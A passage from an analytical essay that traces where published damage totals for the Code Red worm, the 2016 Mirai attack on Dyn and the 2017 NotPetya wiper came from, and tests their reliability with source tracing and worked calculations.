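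Some evidence weighs against a lower total. Rhodes collected reports that the worms had interrupted Qwest's internet service across the country, delayed FedEx deliveries, and led the Defense Department to briefly shut down its public websites. The worm also crashed routers and printers that it tried to contact but could not infect. An estimate based on a cost per infected machine would account for such losses only by chance. But they would have to be very large to offset several hundred thousand machines that cost their owners little or nothing. A total somewhat below $1 billion seems more plausible than $2.6 billion, but the evidence is too limited to rule out either.

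### How the figure gained authority

Within days, the $2.6 billion estimate had appeared in newspapers as far away as New Zealand, where the NZ Herald's *Code Red computer worms costly* credited it to "an independent research firm". Government and academic authors soon gave the firm's figures more weight.

GAO had declined to estimate the cost of the Morris worm in 1989, but its 2001 testimony opened with the statement that Code Red and two other attacks had "already caused billions of dollars of damage". Three pages later, Rhodes named Computer Economics in a footnote as the source of the Code Red estimate. GAO's *Information Security*, the online summary of the testimony, repeats the statement without naming a source, so anyone who cites the summary will seem to be citing a government finding.

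The CAIDA paper did something similar. Its abstract estimates the cost of the epidemic at "in excess of $2.6 billion", right after the count of 359,000 machines. A few paragraphs later, Moore and colleagues write of "the $2.6 billion cost of recovering" from the worms, as though the figure were established and included no lost productivity. They cite a Computer Economics press release.

Moore and colleagues were experts in counting infected machines, not in estimating costs, and they probably included a cost figure to show that the subject mattered. But a reader could easily assume that the cost came from their measurements, and their careful count made it seem more credible. Dividing the cost in the abstract by the number of infected machines gives more than $7,200 per machine, nearly three times what Computer Economics had assumed, because the firm had based its total on a much larger count.

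An earlier claim, that hackers broke into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995, had spread in the same way, as *Viral Load* (Alt, 2005) recounts. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 reports of intrusions, and it multiplied them by 500 because it believed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions. The result appeared hundreds of times in newspapers, magazines and official reports, usually without the original count or the assumed reporting rate.

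### Why nine estimates may count as one

In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) gathered published loss estimates for two dozen large cyber events. He found nine for Code Red, all between $2 billion and $2.75 billion, and chose their average of $2.25 billion. Because the range was narrow, he considered any figure within it reasonable. He acknowledged that the estimates might cluster because publishers had repeated the same source, a risk he thought "one must accept, as there is no way to mitigate it".

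One can partly check the risk by comparing the estimates with Computer Economics' successive totals, which were $2.05 billion, $2.4 billion, $2.6 billion, $2.62 billion and $2.75 billion. If nine writers had each copied one of these, some of them rounding it, their figures would cover almost exactly the range that Johansmeyer found. This doesn't prove that they did, but several of his sources are popular articles listing the worst viruses, and one of those articles says that most such figures online come from a single source.

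The best candidate for a second source is mi2g, a British security consultancy. The table in Cashell and colleagues' report gives mi2g's estimate for Code Red as $2.62 billion, the same as Computer Economics' figure from January 2002. The two firms probably did not reach this figure independently, because their estimates for some other outbreaks differed enormously. For example, mi2g put the damage from the SoBig worm at $30.91 billion, about 28 times Computer Economics' estimate of $1.10 billion.

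Repeating a figure adds no evidence, because people would have repeated it whatever the truth was. The NZ Herald would have printed $2.6 billion whether the real cost was $500 million or $5 billion. A separate estimate does add evidence, because someone who recounted the machines or surveyed a new group of victims would probably have reached a lower figure if the real cost had been lower.

Suppose that each of nine estimates typically misses the true cost by $900 million. If their errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the average will typically miss by $900 million divided by the square root of nine, or $300 million. If all nine are copies, the average will miss by the full $900 million. In general,

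typical error of the average = $900 million × √((1 + 8ρ) / 9)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, from 0 for independent estimates to 1 for copies. If ρ is 0.5, the typical error is about $670 million, which is worse than the average of two independent estimates would achieve.

Estimates can share errors even when nobody copies a total. If two analysts both start from one million infected servers, and the real number was half that, both totals will be too high, and averaging them won't remove the error. To test the $2.6 billion properly, someone would need independent figures for both the number of machines and the costs. CAIDA provided a separate count of machines, at least for the first day, but there doesn't seem to be a separate set of costs.

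## The Mirai attack on Dyn, 2016: an outage without an agreed total

On 21 October 2016, Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many other well-known websites became hard or impossible to reach for hours. Attackers had flooded Dyn, a New Hampshire company that answered internet address lookups for these sites, with traffic, without breaking into the sites' own computers. Only one total for the damage is often repeated, $110 million, whereas Code Red has at least nine published totals. The few other figures for the Dyn attack are partial and measure different things.

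### How one company's failure spread

A browser can't connect to twitter.com until it has the numerical address of Twitter's server. As Abhishta, van Rijswijk-Deij and Nieuwenhuis (2019) describe in *Measuring the Impact of a Successful DDoS Attack on the Customer Behaviour*, the browser queries a resolver, a computer on the user's network that stores recent answers. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the authoritative name server, which holds the official record for that domain. Many companies pay a specialist such as Dyn to run these name servers, partly for protection against denial-of-service attacks. When Dyn's servers stopped answering, the websites were still running, but many browsers could not get their addresses.

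The attack traffic came from cameras, video recorders and other devices infected with a variant of Mirai, malware whose source code had become public a few weeks earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the attackers were trying to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The other companies lost service because they also used Dyn.

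The outage was uneven. In its first statement, copied on the Interesting People mailing list, Dyn stressed that there was never a system-wide failure and that users on the West Coast could still reach the affected sites during the first attack. A resolver that had recently looked up a site could also keep using the stored answer. Kephart reported in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure* that, at the worst point, queries from about 75% of the measuring points used by the monitoring company ThousandEyes went unanswered.

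Reports differ even on how long the outage lasted. Dyn said, according to Tripwire, that the first attack disrupted service for about two hours, the second for about one, and a third had no effect on customers. But Catchpoint's *Dyn DNS Outage* (2016) shows three periods of trouble for Twitter, totaling about eight hours. Both accounts could be right, because Catchpoint measured one site from around the world and Dyn described its own service. An estimate that multiplies revenue per hour by hours of outage would be nearly three times as large with Catchpoint's duration as with Dyn's.

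The losses were also spread over a great many companies. Simon, who worked for the security ratings company BitSight, reported in *DNS Outage Sheds Light on Service Provider Reliance and Cyber Risk Aggregation* that roughly 3,500 companies had at least one domain with Dyn and about 500 relied on it for all their domains. BitSight also found that including companies whose suppliers used Dyn raised the number affected by more than half. Kephart's own blog had problems, although it was only indirectly connected to Dyn.

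Dyn's own costs were direct loss, but nearly all the other losses were downstream, falling on Dyn's customers and on businesses that relied on them. A question limited to direct loss would exclude most of the harm. A bottom-up estimate that included downstream loss would need figures from thousands of companies, most of which had no obligation to publish any.

### What Sony and Dyn lost

Sony is the only affected company with a widely available loss figure. In 2020, the Department of Justice announced the guilty plea of a person who was a juvenile at the time of the attack. It reported Sony's own estimate that its losses "included approximately $2.7 million in net revenue". The word "included" suggests that Sony had other costs. The department also mentioned losses at Dyn, Southern New Hampshire University and other victims, including advertising revenue and repair costs, but gave no amounts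 for them.

Most attempts to measure Dyn's loss have counted domains. BitSight examined 178,000 domains that used Dyn before the attack and found that more than 14,000, roughly 8%, had stopped using it afterwards, according to Corero's *Financial Impact of Mirai DDoS Attack on Dyn Revealed in New Data*. A BitSight researcher told CIO Dive that Dyn had lost "a pretty big chunk of their customer base". But a domain count doesn't show how many customers left, because one company can own hundreds of domains, and it gives an abandoned website the same weight as a busy shop.

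Many of the departures also seem to have been temporary. Abhishta and colleagues found that the number of domains using Dyn began to recover within a day or so, and they criticised industry reports, including Corero's, for ignoring domains that came back. Over the 20 days after the attack, an average of about 220 domains left Dyn each day and 211 joined, so the total fell by about 190 over the period. Before the attack, Dyn had been gaining 127 domains a day. If that growth would otherwise have continued, the attack left Dyn about 2,700 domains short, or 1.6% of its total. This estimate excludes domains that left on the day of the attack and did not return.

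*No Time for Downtime* (Haq, claffy and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result with a stricter test. It followed about 106,000 of Dyn's domains for 20 days and ignored any change that lasted less than three days. Only 1,836 (1.7%) left Dyn, and some later returned. Another 1,361 kept Dyn but added a second provider.

The three-day rule may explain much of the gap between 1.7% and 8%. A company that already had a second provider could drop Dyn during the attack and restore it afterwards. BitSight, which made its comparison immediately after the attack, would count that as a departure, but Haq and colleagues would not. Corero noted that domains with several providers made up the largest group of departures in BitSight's data.

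Dyn could still have lost a larger share of its revenue than of its domains. Haq and colleagues found that about 43% of Dyn's customers among the 100 most popular websites left or added another provider, compared with 3% of all the domains in the study. Popular sites presumably paid Dyn more, but those that only added a provider may have kept paying it the same amount.

None of these sources gives the lost business a value in dollars. Oracle bought Dyn for more than $600 million, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dyn* page. As a very rough estimate, if Dyn's value were proportional to its number of domains, losing 8% of them would cost about $48 million and losing 1.7% about $10 million. The real relationship could be quite different, because the price covered the whole company and Oracle agreed to it after the attack. Most of the loss would also be a transfer to Dyn's competitors, which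 gained the departing customers.

### The $110 million figure

The earliest source for the $110 million seems to be CNNMoney's *'Unprecedented' cyberattack involved tens of millions of IP addresses* (2016), published the day after the attack. It quotes John van Siclen, chief executive of Dynatrace, a company that sells website monitoring, as saying the disruption may have cost companies "up to $110 million in revenue and sales". The article doesn't explain how he arrived at this, and no calculation seems to have been published elsewhere. Slashdot's *Dyn Executive Responds To Friday's DDOS Attack* repeated the figure and credited CNN.

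In an article for Digital Commerce 360, Dynatrace reported problems at about 20 of the 50 largest online retailers. It also found that the attack had affected 77 of the more than 150 news, social media and hospitality websites it regularly monitored, reducing their availability to 89%. The article gives no dollar total.

It is hard to get $110 million from these measurements alone. For an 11% loss of revenue to total $110 million, the 77 sites would normally have to earn about $1 billion over the same period, or $13 million each. That is implausibly high for most news and hospitality sites, even over a full day, so Van Siclen's figure probably included retailers, and perhaps companies that Dynatrace did not monitor.

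Amazon, the largest retailer, may not have lost much, though. The Department of Justice listed it among the sites that were unreachable or available only intermittently, but BTW Media reports that Amazon used more than one DNS provider and that its main problem was slow loading.

A total of $110 million would average about $31,000 for each of the 3,500 companies that used Dyn, which is possible. But reaching that total would take about 41 losses the size of Sony's $2.7 million, and few of the affected companies were as large as Sony. A total in the tens of millions seems more plausible, though a few large undisclosed losses could make it much higher.

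The estimate of "up to $110 million" is a maximum, so it is consistent with a loss of $30 million. A resolver who saw the $110 million figure in a headline might still take it as enough for a Yes on the Manifold question on loss of control, which has a $100 million threshold.

Later writers have given higher estimates without more evidence. Frady, in *This Is the Most Damaging Cyber Attack in History*, acknowledges that nobody has published a full breakdown for Mirai, but puts its cost at "a sum starting in the hundreds of millions". That figure seems to cover all of Mirai's attacks, including earlier ones on Rutgers University, and Frady does not explain where it comes from.

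### Sales that customers only delayed

Roberts (2016), in *Hackers Pose Threat to Retailers’ Cyber Sales Plans*, compared the outage to a physical shop closing, with "no customers and no sales". This is accurate for the hours of the outage, but many of those customers could return in the evening. Labour spent repairing a wiped computer can't be recovered, whereas customers may still make most of the purchases blocked by an outage of a few hours. Multiplying revenue per hour by hours of outage counts all of these purchases as lost.

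Suppose an online retailer normally takes $100,000 an hour and a DNS attack lasts two hours. Multiplying the two gives a loss of $200,000, but if a quarter of the customers can still reach the site, the attack blocks only $150,000 of sales. The table shows what might happen to those blocked sales.

| What the blocked customers do | Value of sales | Sales lost by this retailer | Sales lost by all retailers together |
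|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from the same retailer that evening | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy from a rival | $37,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Never buy | $22,500 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Total | $150,000 | $60,000 | $22,500 |

The retailer loses $60,000 of sales, less than a third of the simple estimate. If it would have spent 70 cents on goods and delivery for every dollar of sales, it loses $18,000 of profit. On the same assumption, all retailers together lose $6,750 of profit, to which an economist would add the inconvenience to customers. A news report could call any of these figures the cost of the attack, even though they all cover the same two hours.

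The shares in the table are invented, and the right ones are hard to find. Readers of the Slashdot article disagreed about them. One said he would place his order a day or two later. Others replied that impulse purchases disappear when people have time to reconsider, and that shops recover only some of their lost sales after a blizzard. The answer probably depends on what the company sells. Someone who wants a new coat can wait until evening, but someone who needs a hotel room or a meal that afternoon will probably go elsewhere.

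Other business models complicate the calculation. Netflix and Spotify charge many of their users a monthly fee, so they lose little of that revenue during a few hours offline unless customers cancel or demand refunds. Simon noted that companies such as Twitter and Spotify might have to compensate advertisers for ads that nobody saw. Companies that used customer support software such as Zendesk might have a backlog of requests that staff could clear later, perhaps with some overtime.

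A retailer could get a better estimate by comparing its sales for the whole day or week with those of a normal one, so that sales delayed until the evening aren't counted as lost. But ordinary variation can hide a loss of this size. If the retailer in the example usually takes $1.5 million a day, and this typically varies by 5%, or $75,000, from one day to the next, its $60,000 loss is smaller than the normal variation.

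CNNMoney does not specify whether van Siclen subtracted delayed sales. If he didn't, and customers later made a tenth of the purchases he counted as lost, subtracting those would lower his maximum from $110 million to $99 million. The Department of Justice also does not explain whether Sony's $2.7 million excludes game purchases that players made the next day instead.

### The number of devices and the cost to their owners

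The day after the attack, Dyn announced that it had seen tens of millions of internet addresses associated with Mirai. Within a week, its executive Scott Hilton had reduced the estimate to "up to 100,000 malicious endpoints", as Tripwire reported. Hilton explained that a "retry storm" had made the botnet look much larger than it was. When resolvers got no answer from Dyn, they sent their queries again, and the repeats from ordinary users' networks were hard to tell apart from the attack. bit-tech's *Dyn downgrades Mirai botnet size estimate* (2016) called the revision an embarrassing admission of how few devices it took to cripple Dyn.

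If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the device count fell by a factor of at least 200, and any damage estimate that multiplied it by a fixed cost per machine would fall by the same factor. At Code Red's $2,600 per machine, for example, the total would drop from $52 billion to $260 million. The harm was the same under either count, because the websites had been unreachable for the same number of hours.

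In a worm outbreak, the infected machines are usually the ones that need repairs, so the cost depends partly on how many there are. In the Dyn attack, the infected devices produced the traffic, and the main losses fell on companies that Mirai had never infected. Dynatrace's article describes the attack as "affecting 100,000 endpoints", which makes the infected devices sound like the victims.

A count of devices helps estimate what the attack cost their owners. To study this cost, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, infected devices with Mirai in a laboratory and measured how much extra electricity and bandwidth the devices used. According to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018), only two of the devices they bought could still run the malware. One, a camera, used more than 13% more electricity when infected, and the other,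 a video recorder, used less than 1% more.

The researchers' best-known result concerns an attack in September 2016 on KrebsOnSecurity, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs. They estimated that it cost device owners $323,973.75, or $13.50 for each of 24,000 devices. According to Osborne's *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000*, the attack lasted 77 hours, and each hour cost $4,207.03 in bandwidth and $0.42 in electricity. These figures match the published total only if $0.42 is the cost for the entire botnet. Electricity for the whole attack would then have cost about $32, and bandwidth would account for nearly all of the total.

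Most home internet users pay a flat monthly fee, so they would not have seen this cost on their bills. For this reason, KrebsOnSecurity (2018) suspected that $13.50 was too high. The researchers replied that internet providers still have to supply the extra bandwidth and will probably pass the cost on to customers eventually. This is a fair argument for counting some cost, but the extra cost to a provider with spare capacity could be close to zero.

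IoT Council's *How Data Breaches Are Hitting Consumer Wallets* lists the Dyn attack among the cases the researchers examined, but neither it nor the other coverage gives a separate cost for Dyn. The Register described the attack on Krebs as "Dyn-based", so a reader could mistake the $323,973.75 for a Dyn figure.

The Krebs estimate works out to about 17.5 cents per device per hour. If 100,000 devices attacked Dyn at the same hourly cost, their owners lost about $53,000 over three hours or $140,000 over eight. If there had been 20 million devices, the owners would have lost $10.5 million to $28 million. These figures are rough because the devices may have sent more or less traffic to Dyn than to Krebs's site, but with the corrected count the owners' losses were almost certainly tiny compared with Sony's.

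KrebsOnSecurity reported that federal authorities often want losses of $50,000 to $100,000 before they pursue a denial-of-service case, and that many investigations fail because victims don't come forward. Adding the cost to device owners could help a case reach the minimum. The $53,000 estimate for the attack on Dyn would, on its own, just meet a minimum of $50,000 but not one of $100,000.

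## NotPetya, 2017: where the $10 billion comes from

Most accounts of NotPetya, a wiper that spread from Ukraine to more than 60 countries in June 2017, put the damage at $10 billion. The figure comes from the White House, which does not seem to have published the calculation behind it. But several large companies reported their own losses to shareholders, so a bottom-up estimate is more practical for NotPetya than for Code Red or the attack on Dyn.

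The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as the Russian military, took over the server that distributed updates for M.E.Doc, a program Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. On 27 June they sent out NotPetya as an update. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve study of the attack's effect on supply chains, describes two ways it then spread through a company's network. It entered unpatched Windows computers with EternalBlue, a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. Victims saw a demand for $300 in Bitcoin, but paying was useless because the attackers kept no record of the decryption codes.

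One office in Ukraine could expose a whole multinational company. Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who wrote a book about the attackers, told the podcaster Rhysider that, as far as he knew, the shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on only one computer, in Odessa. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It lost about $300 million, part of which was revenue from interrupted shipping. That is about $6,100 per reinstalled machine, more than twice the per-machine figure for Code Red.

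### From "billions" to $10 billion

The White House publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya on 15 February 2018. Its statement, as Volz (2018) reported for Reuters, said the malware had caused "billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas". Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* also quotes the statement as calling it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". The statement gave no total.

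The $10 billion figure appeared six months later, in Greenberg's Wired article of 22 August. He attributed it to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, had confirmed. Bossert's confirmation is good evidence that the assessment existed and gave that figure, but it doesn't show which costs the assessment included, whether it counted losses to the victims' customers, or whether officials added up reported losses or used a model.

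The White House Council of Economic Advisers did publish a general report on the cost of cyberattacks, *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy*, in the same month as the statement. The Council called share-price reactions the "least subjective" measure of what an attack costs a listed company. Using events up to January 2017, five months before NotPetya, it found an average loss of $498 million per event and a median of $15 million.

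There is no public evidence that the $10 billion assessment used share prices, but the total would depend heavily on whether it did. Crosignani and colleagues found that shares in eight companies hit by NotPetya fell by about 5% on average around the time the companies disclosed the damage. For a company worth $50 billion, a 5% fall is $2.5 billion, more than the eight companies' combined reported costs. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since Maersk, Merck and Beiersdorf disclosed their losses along with quarterly results. The Council of Economic Advisers excluded announcements close to quarterly results for this reason.

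Later writers often omit that the $10 billion figure came through a magazine. An article on The Loop, a political science blog, calls it the "official US government estimate". This is less misleading than crediting GAO with an estimate of the Morris worm's cost, because the White House seems to have made an assessment. But the February statement gives the damage only as "billions".

### What the companies reported

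The first totals were far below $10 billion. In 2017, the security company Cybereason added up the losses that seven companies had announced and reached $592.5 million. Cybereason's *NotPetya's fiscal impact* explains that the total combined lost quarterly revenue, lost annual revenue and extra expenses, such as $7.1 million at the food company Mondelez. Cybereason warned that several companies were still calculating their losses and that it might have missed others. A report co-written by the risk analysis firm Cyence put the cost to the world economy at $850 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber attacks could cost the global economy £40 billion*.

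Wired's article listed losses for six companies: $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $384 million for the French construction company Saint-Gobain, $300 million for Maersk, $188 million for Mondelez and $129 million for the manufacturer Reckitt Benckiser. The report *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* prints the same figures beside the White House's $10 billion. They add up to $2.27 billion, less than a quarter of the White House total.

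Crosignani and colleagues give losses for three more companies: $92 million for the hospital transcription company Nuance, $43 million for the skincare company Beiersdorf and $15 million for the advertising group WPP. In an October 2020 draft, they also give a loss of at least $2 million for the law firm DLA Piper. These four losses bring the total for ten companies to about $2.4 billion.

Several of the companies have more than one published figure. Some of the lower figures come from a 2017 Council on Foreign Relations review of what companies had announced by then. The highest figures for Merck and FedEx come from a 2026 article by Johansmeyer for the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

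| Company | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $260 million | $1.7 billion |
| FedEx | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Saint-Gobain | $384 million | $387 million |
| Maersk | $200 million | $350 million |
| Mondelez | $150 million | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | $129 million |
| Nuance | $68 million | $92 million |
| Total | $1.48 billion | $3.85 billion |

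Merck and FedEx account for about 90% of the difference between the two totals. FedEx's figure rose from $300 million to $400 million as the disruption at TNT Express, its European subsidiary, continued. Six weeks after the attack, TNT was still handling some operations manually. Johansmeyer attributes the $1 billion to publicly available data but doesn't break it down. That figure may include costs from later years.

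There are at least four figures for NotPetya's impact on Merck. Johansmeyer says the company disclosed an impact of $260 million, and presumes this was net of insurance. Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's 2017 costs at $670 million, covering lost sales, manufacturing and repairs. Wired reported $870 million. The fourth figure, $1.7 billion, combines $1.4 billion in property insurance and $275 million in cyber insurance.

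An insured loss can include costs that a company's first announcement missed, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than the company's own accounts, because it depends on what the policy covers and which claims the insurer accepts. DLA Piper, for example, took its insurer Hiscox to court for refusing to pay for damage from NotPetya.

Companies also differed in what they counted as a loss. In the first half of 2017, the attack cost Saint-Gobain $258 million in sales but only $76 million in operating income. If the $387 million in the table is lost sales, and the ratio of lost income to lost sales stayed the same, the company lost only about $114 million in operating income.

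Beiersdorf's $43 million may have been mostly delayed sales. The company said €35 million of sales, roughly $40 million, had moved from the second quarter to the third. It also had other costs, such as hiring outside experts and using other factories, but was still adding these up at the time. At Mondelez, by contrast, $84 million of the $180 million that Crosignani and colleagues report went on investigating the attack and restoring networks.

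The $2.4 billion for ten companies therefore probably overstates what those ten lost, although it leaves out every victim that published nothing.

### Testing a total of $4.9 billion

Johansmeyer's article has the highest bottom-up total, $4.9 billion. It combines three kinds of figure.

| Item | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $1.7 billion | Insured loss |
| Saint-Gobain, Mondelez, Reckitt Benckiser, Nuance and others | $1.3 billion | Insured loss |
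| FedEx | $1 billion | Reported loss |
| Ukraine | $560 million | Upper limit of a minister's estimate |
| Maersk | $300 million | Reported loss |

Using Wired's figures for Merck and FedEx instead would lower the total to about $3.4 billion. The $1.3 billion is also hard to check. The highest figures that the four named firms announced add up to only about $800 million, so the remaining $500 million must come from the unnamed companies or from costs the four did not announce.

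Johansmeyer assumes that companies without a published estimate had minimal losses, because large listed companies would probably have disclosed any material ones. WPP's disclosure gives this some support, because if a company of that size reported a loss of only $15 million, few listed companies are likely to have hidden losses of several hundred million dollars.

But what counts as material depends on a company's size. A company as large as Merck might reasonably decide not to mention a $40 million loss, which is 0.1% of its annual revenue. Private companies, hospitals and government agencies often had no duty to tell investors anything. Greenberg told Rhysider that the known multinational victims were the public companies that had to declare their damages, and that "we may never know the full extent" of the others.

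The article's own estimate for Russia also conflicts with the assumption. Johansmeyer estimated that about 20 Russian companies lost a total of $245 million, although he had no published losses for any of them. Maersk had lost 1% of its revenue and Merck 0.65%. He applied these rates to the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank, which gave a combined loss of $880 million to $1.4 billion. Because neither company's main operations had stopped, he took 20% of the lower figure, about $180 million, and acknowledged that the 20% was arbitrary. He then added $65 million for the other 18 companies.

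The 0.65% for Merck is based on a loss of $260 million, but the worldwide tally uses $1.7 billion, which includes the insured part and is about 4% of Merck's revenue. At that rate, Rosneft and Sberbank would have lost a combined $6 billion, and 20% of that is $1.2 billion. This is probably far too high for two companies that kept operating, but it shows how little the Russian figure depends on evidence from Russia.

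Undisclosed losses would have to total $5.1 billion to raise the estimate from $4.9 billion to $10 billion. That would take about 100 companies losing $50 million each, which is more than Beiersdorf lost, or about 1,000 companies losing $5 million each. A hundred unreported losses of $50 million seem unlikely, while a thousand smaller ones are possible because the malware reached more than 60 countries, but there is no count of victims outside Ukraine and Russia to check this. Undisclosed losses were probably more than minimal, but they could easily have been $1 billion or $2 billion rather than $5 billion.

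### Half a percent of Ukraine's economy

Ukraine was the target of the attack and had most of the infections, but it accounts for only $560 million of the tally. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces this figure through the scholar Lennart Maschmeyer's work to a report by the Ukrainian news outlet hromadske. That report cited an Associated Press article, apparently no longer available, in which Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, said his "boldest assumption" was that the damage could reach 0.5% of GDP.

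The minister gave an upper limit, which later writers treated as an estimate. Nobody seems to have published his method. Johansmeyer suggests that the loss could have been as low as $200 million, but this figure isn't a measurement either. It is roughly 0.2% of GDP, which insurance scholars have proposed as the minimum for a significant event, and he reasons that NotPetya must have reached that minimum.

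A loss of 0.5% equals slightly less than two days of Ukraine's output. According to Rhysider and Greenberg, the attack shut down 22 banks, the postal service, and card payments on the Kyiv metro, and one researcher counted more than 300 companies that it had brought down. But most of the economy kept running, and the attack came the day before a public holiday. The 0.5% estimate therefore seems high for the first week, although repairs and lost records could have added to the cost for months.

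A statistic from the security company ESET has added to the confusion. Axios reported that NotPetya did 80% of its damage in Ukraine, while Johansmeyer cites ESET as finding that Ukraine had 75% of infections. If 80% of the financial damage was in Ukraine, a worldwide total of $10 billion would put Ukraine's loss at $8 billion, or about 7% of its GDP. If Ukraine instead lost $560 million, the worldwide total would be only $700 million, which is less than Wired lists for Merck alone. ESET was almost certainly counting infections, and an infected computer at Merck cost far more than a typical one in Ukraine.

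### A model that gives $3 billion to $57 billion

Two groups of researchers have used models to estimate the losses that spread beyond the companies NotPetya infected. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) models how a failure at one firm cascades through the economy. It adapts input-output analysis, a method economists normally apply to whole industries, to incidents at individual firms, and compares the results with a case in which the damages were known.

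Input-output analysis starts with a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. In its standard form,

x = Ax + d

where x is the list of each industry's total output, d is what final customers buy, and A is a grid of fixed ratios, such as the 5 cents of shipping that a manufacturer might need for every dollar of goods. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. The solution includes indirect effects, such as the steel needed to build the lorries that deliver the goods.

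The fixed ratios make the results very sensitive to whether customers can find a substitute. Suppose a shipping company fails to provide $100 million of services to manufacturers that need 5 cents of shipping per dollar of goods. The manufacturers lose $2 billion of output if they can't find another carrier, but only $200 million if they replace 90% of the missing shipping. Neither figure includes effects on the manufacturers' own customers.

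Welburn and Strong's estimates of NotPetya's cost ranged from $3 billion to $57 billion, according to Johansmeyer. A range this wide is little help in choosing a single total, but it may accurately reflect how uncertain downstream losses are. The low end is close to the sum of reported losses, and the high end is nearly six times the White House's estimate.

In his 2026 survey of large cyber events, Johansmeyer treated the estimates at both ends of the range as outliers, citing the range's width and a "fluid methodology". That left three estimates between $8 billion and $10 billion, which he described as a tight range. He chose $10 billion because he considered its source, the White House, the most credible.

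As with Code Red, the narrow range may reflect repetition rather than agreement. Johansmeyer discloses that the $8 billion estimate was his own "off-the-cuff remark" at an insurance workshop. He gives the average of the three estimates as $9.3 billion, so the third must also be about $10 billion, and it probably repeats the White House figure. He excluded the only estimates that came from a published model but kept his own casual remark. His choice of $10 billion may still be right, but the other two estimates add almost no evidence for it.

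### Losses passed on to customers

Crosignani and colleagues estimated downstream loss from changes in companies' profits. They searched US Securities and Exchange Commission filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for victims of NotPetya. They excluded Ukrainian and Russian firms and organisations without public accounts, and dropped Saint-Gobain and DLA Piper for lack of supply-chain data. This left eight listed companies, which together reported costs of $1.8 billion. They then used a commercial database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight.

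The study compares these customers with similar firms whose suppliers escaped the attack. In its example, two American makers of medical equipment are about the same size, but firm A ships its goods with Maersk and firm B with Evergreen Marine. NotPetya disrupted Maersk and not Evergreen, for reasons that had nothing to do with firm A or firm B. If A's profits then fell relative to B's, the attack is a likely cause. The data cover 15,781 firms from 2014 to 2018, and the equation is, in simplified form,

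profit ÷ assets = the firm's usual level + the peer group's level that year + β × affected

where profit is before interest and tax, and the peer group contains firms of similar size in the same industry and country. "Affected" is 1 for customers of the eight companies in 2017 and 2018, and 0 otherwise.

β was −0.013, with a standard error of 0.006, so affected customers earned 1.3 cents less per dollar of assets than similar firms. The median firm in the sample earned about 5 cents. The drop was 2.9 cents for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the industry concerned and essentially zero for those with five or more, which makes sense if the cause was a missing supplier. The study found no clear effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers.

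The study provides fairly good evidence that many customers suffered, but the gap it finds between affected and unaffected firms could overstate or understate the loss to the economy. Some unaffected firms probably won business from affected rivals, which would widen the gap without adding to the total loss. Some firms in the comparison group may also have had private suppliers whose NotPetya infections went unreported, which would narrow the gap.

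Turning this result into dollars is much harder. Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' loss at $7.3 billion, four times the losses of the eight companies, and called the estimate conservative. They calculated it by combining β with the number of customers, average assets and average profit rate in each of four size groups.

Repeating the calculation with the published averages suggests a problem. The customers' combined profits are about $558 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion, which matches the published figure. But β measures a fall in profits equal to 1.3% of assets, not 1.3% of profits. The customers' combined assets are about $9.1 trillion, and 1.3% of that is $118 billion a year.

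A loss of $118 billion isn't believable either, since it is about 65 times what the eight companies lost. The regression gives every customer equal weight, but the dollar total depends mainly on the largest quarter of them, which own about 80% of the assets. Very large companies probably have more alternative suppliers, so their profits may have fallen little or not at all. The table shows how much the total depends on which customers the average result applies to.

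| Assumption about the customers | Loss in one year |
|---|---|
| All lose 1.3% of their profits | $7.3 billion |
| The smaller half lose 1.3% of their assets, and the rest lose nothing | $4.3 billion |
| All but the largest quarter lose 1.3% of their assets | $22.6 billion |
| All lose 1.3% of their assets | $118 billion |

Even if the method behind the $7.3 billion estimate were sound, the uncertainty in β would make the estimate imprecise. Two standard errors either side of −0.013 gives a range from −0.001 to −0.025, or losses of about $0.6 billion to $14 billion.

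The estimate also fell by about half in a year because the researchers changed their analysis. In July 2020, Roland (2020) reported it as $15 billion in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*. The October draft of the study put it at $10 billion, and the July 2021 version put it at $7.3 billion.

The final figure probably fits the White House's total only by coincidence. Adding the $7.3 billion to the eight companies' $1.8 billion, Saint-Gobain's $387 million and Ukraine's $560 million gives almost exactly $10 billion. But the same sum with the study's first estimate comes to nearly $18 billion, and there is no evidence that the White House counted customers' losses at all.

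### Whether to accept the $10 billion

The best reason to accept the White House figure is that the government had access to more information than the public. The FBI investigated the attack with some of the affected companies, and Rhysider notes that the FBI's findings remain unknown. Officials may have had loss figures from private companies and foreign governments that no outside researcher could include.

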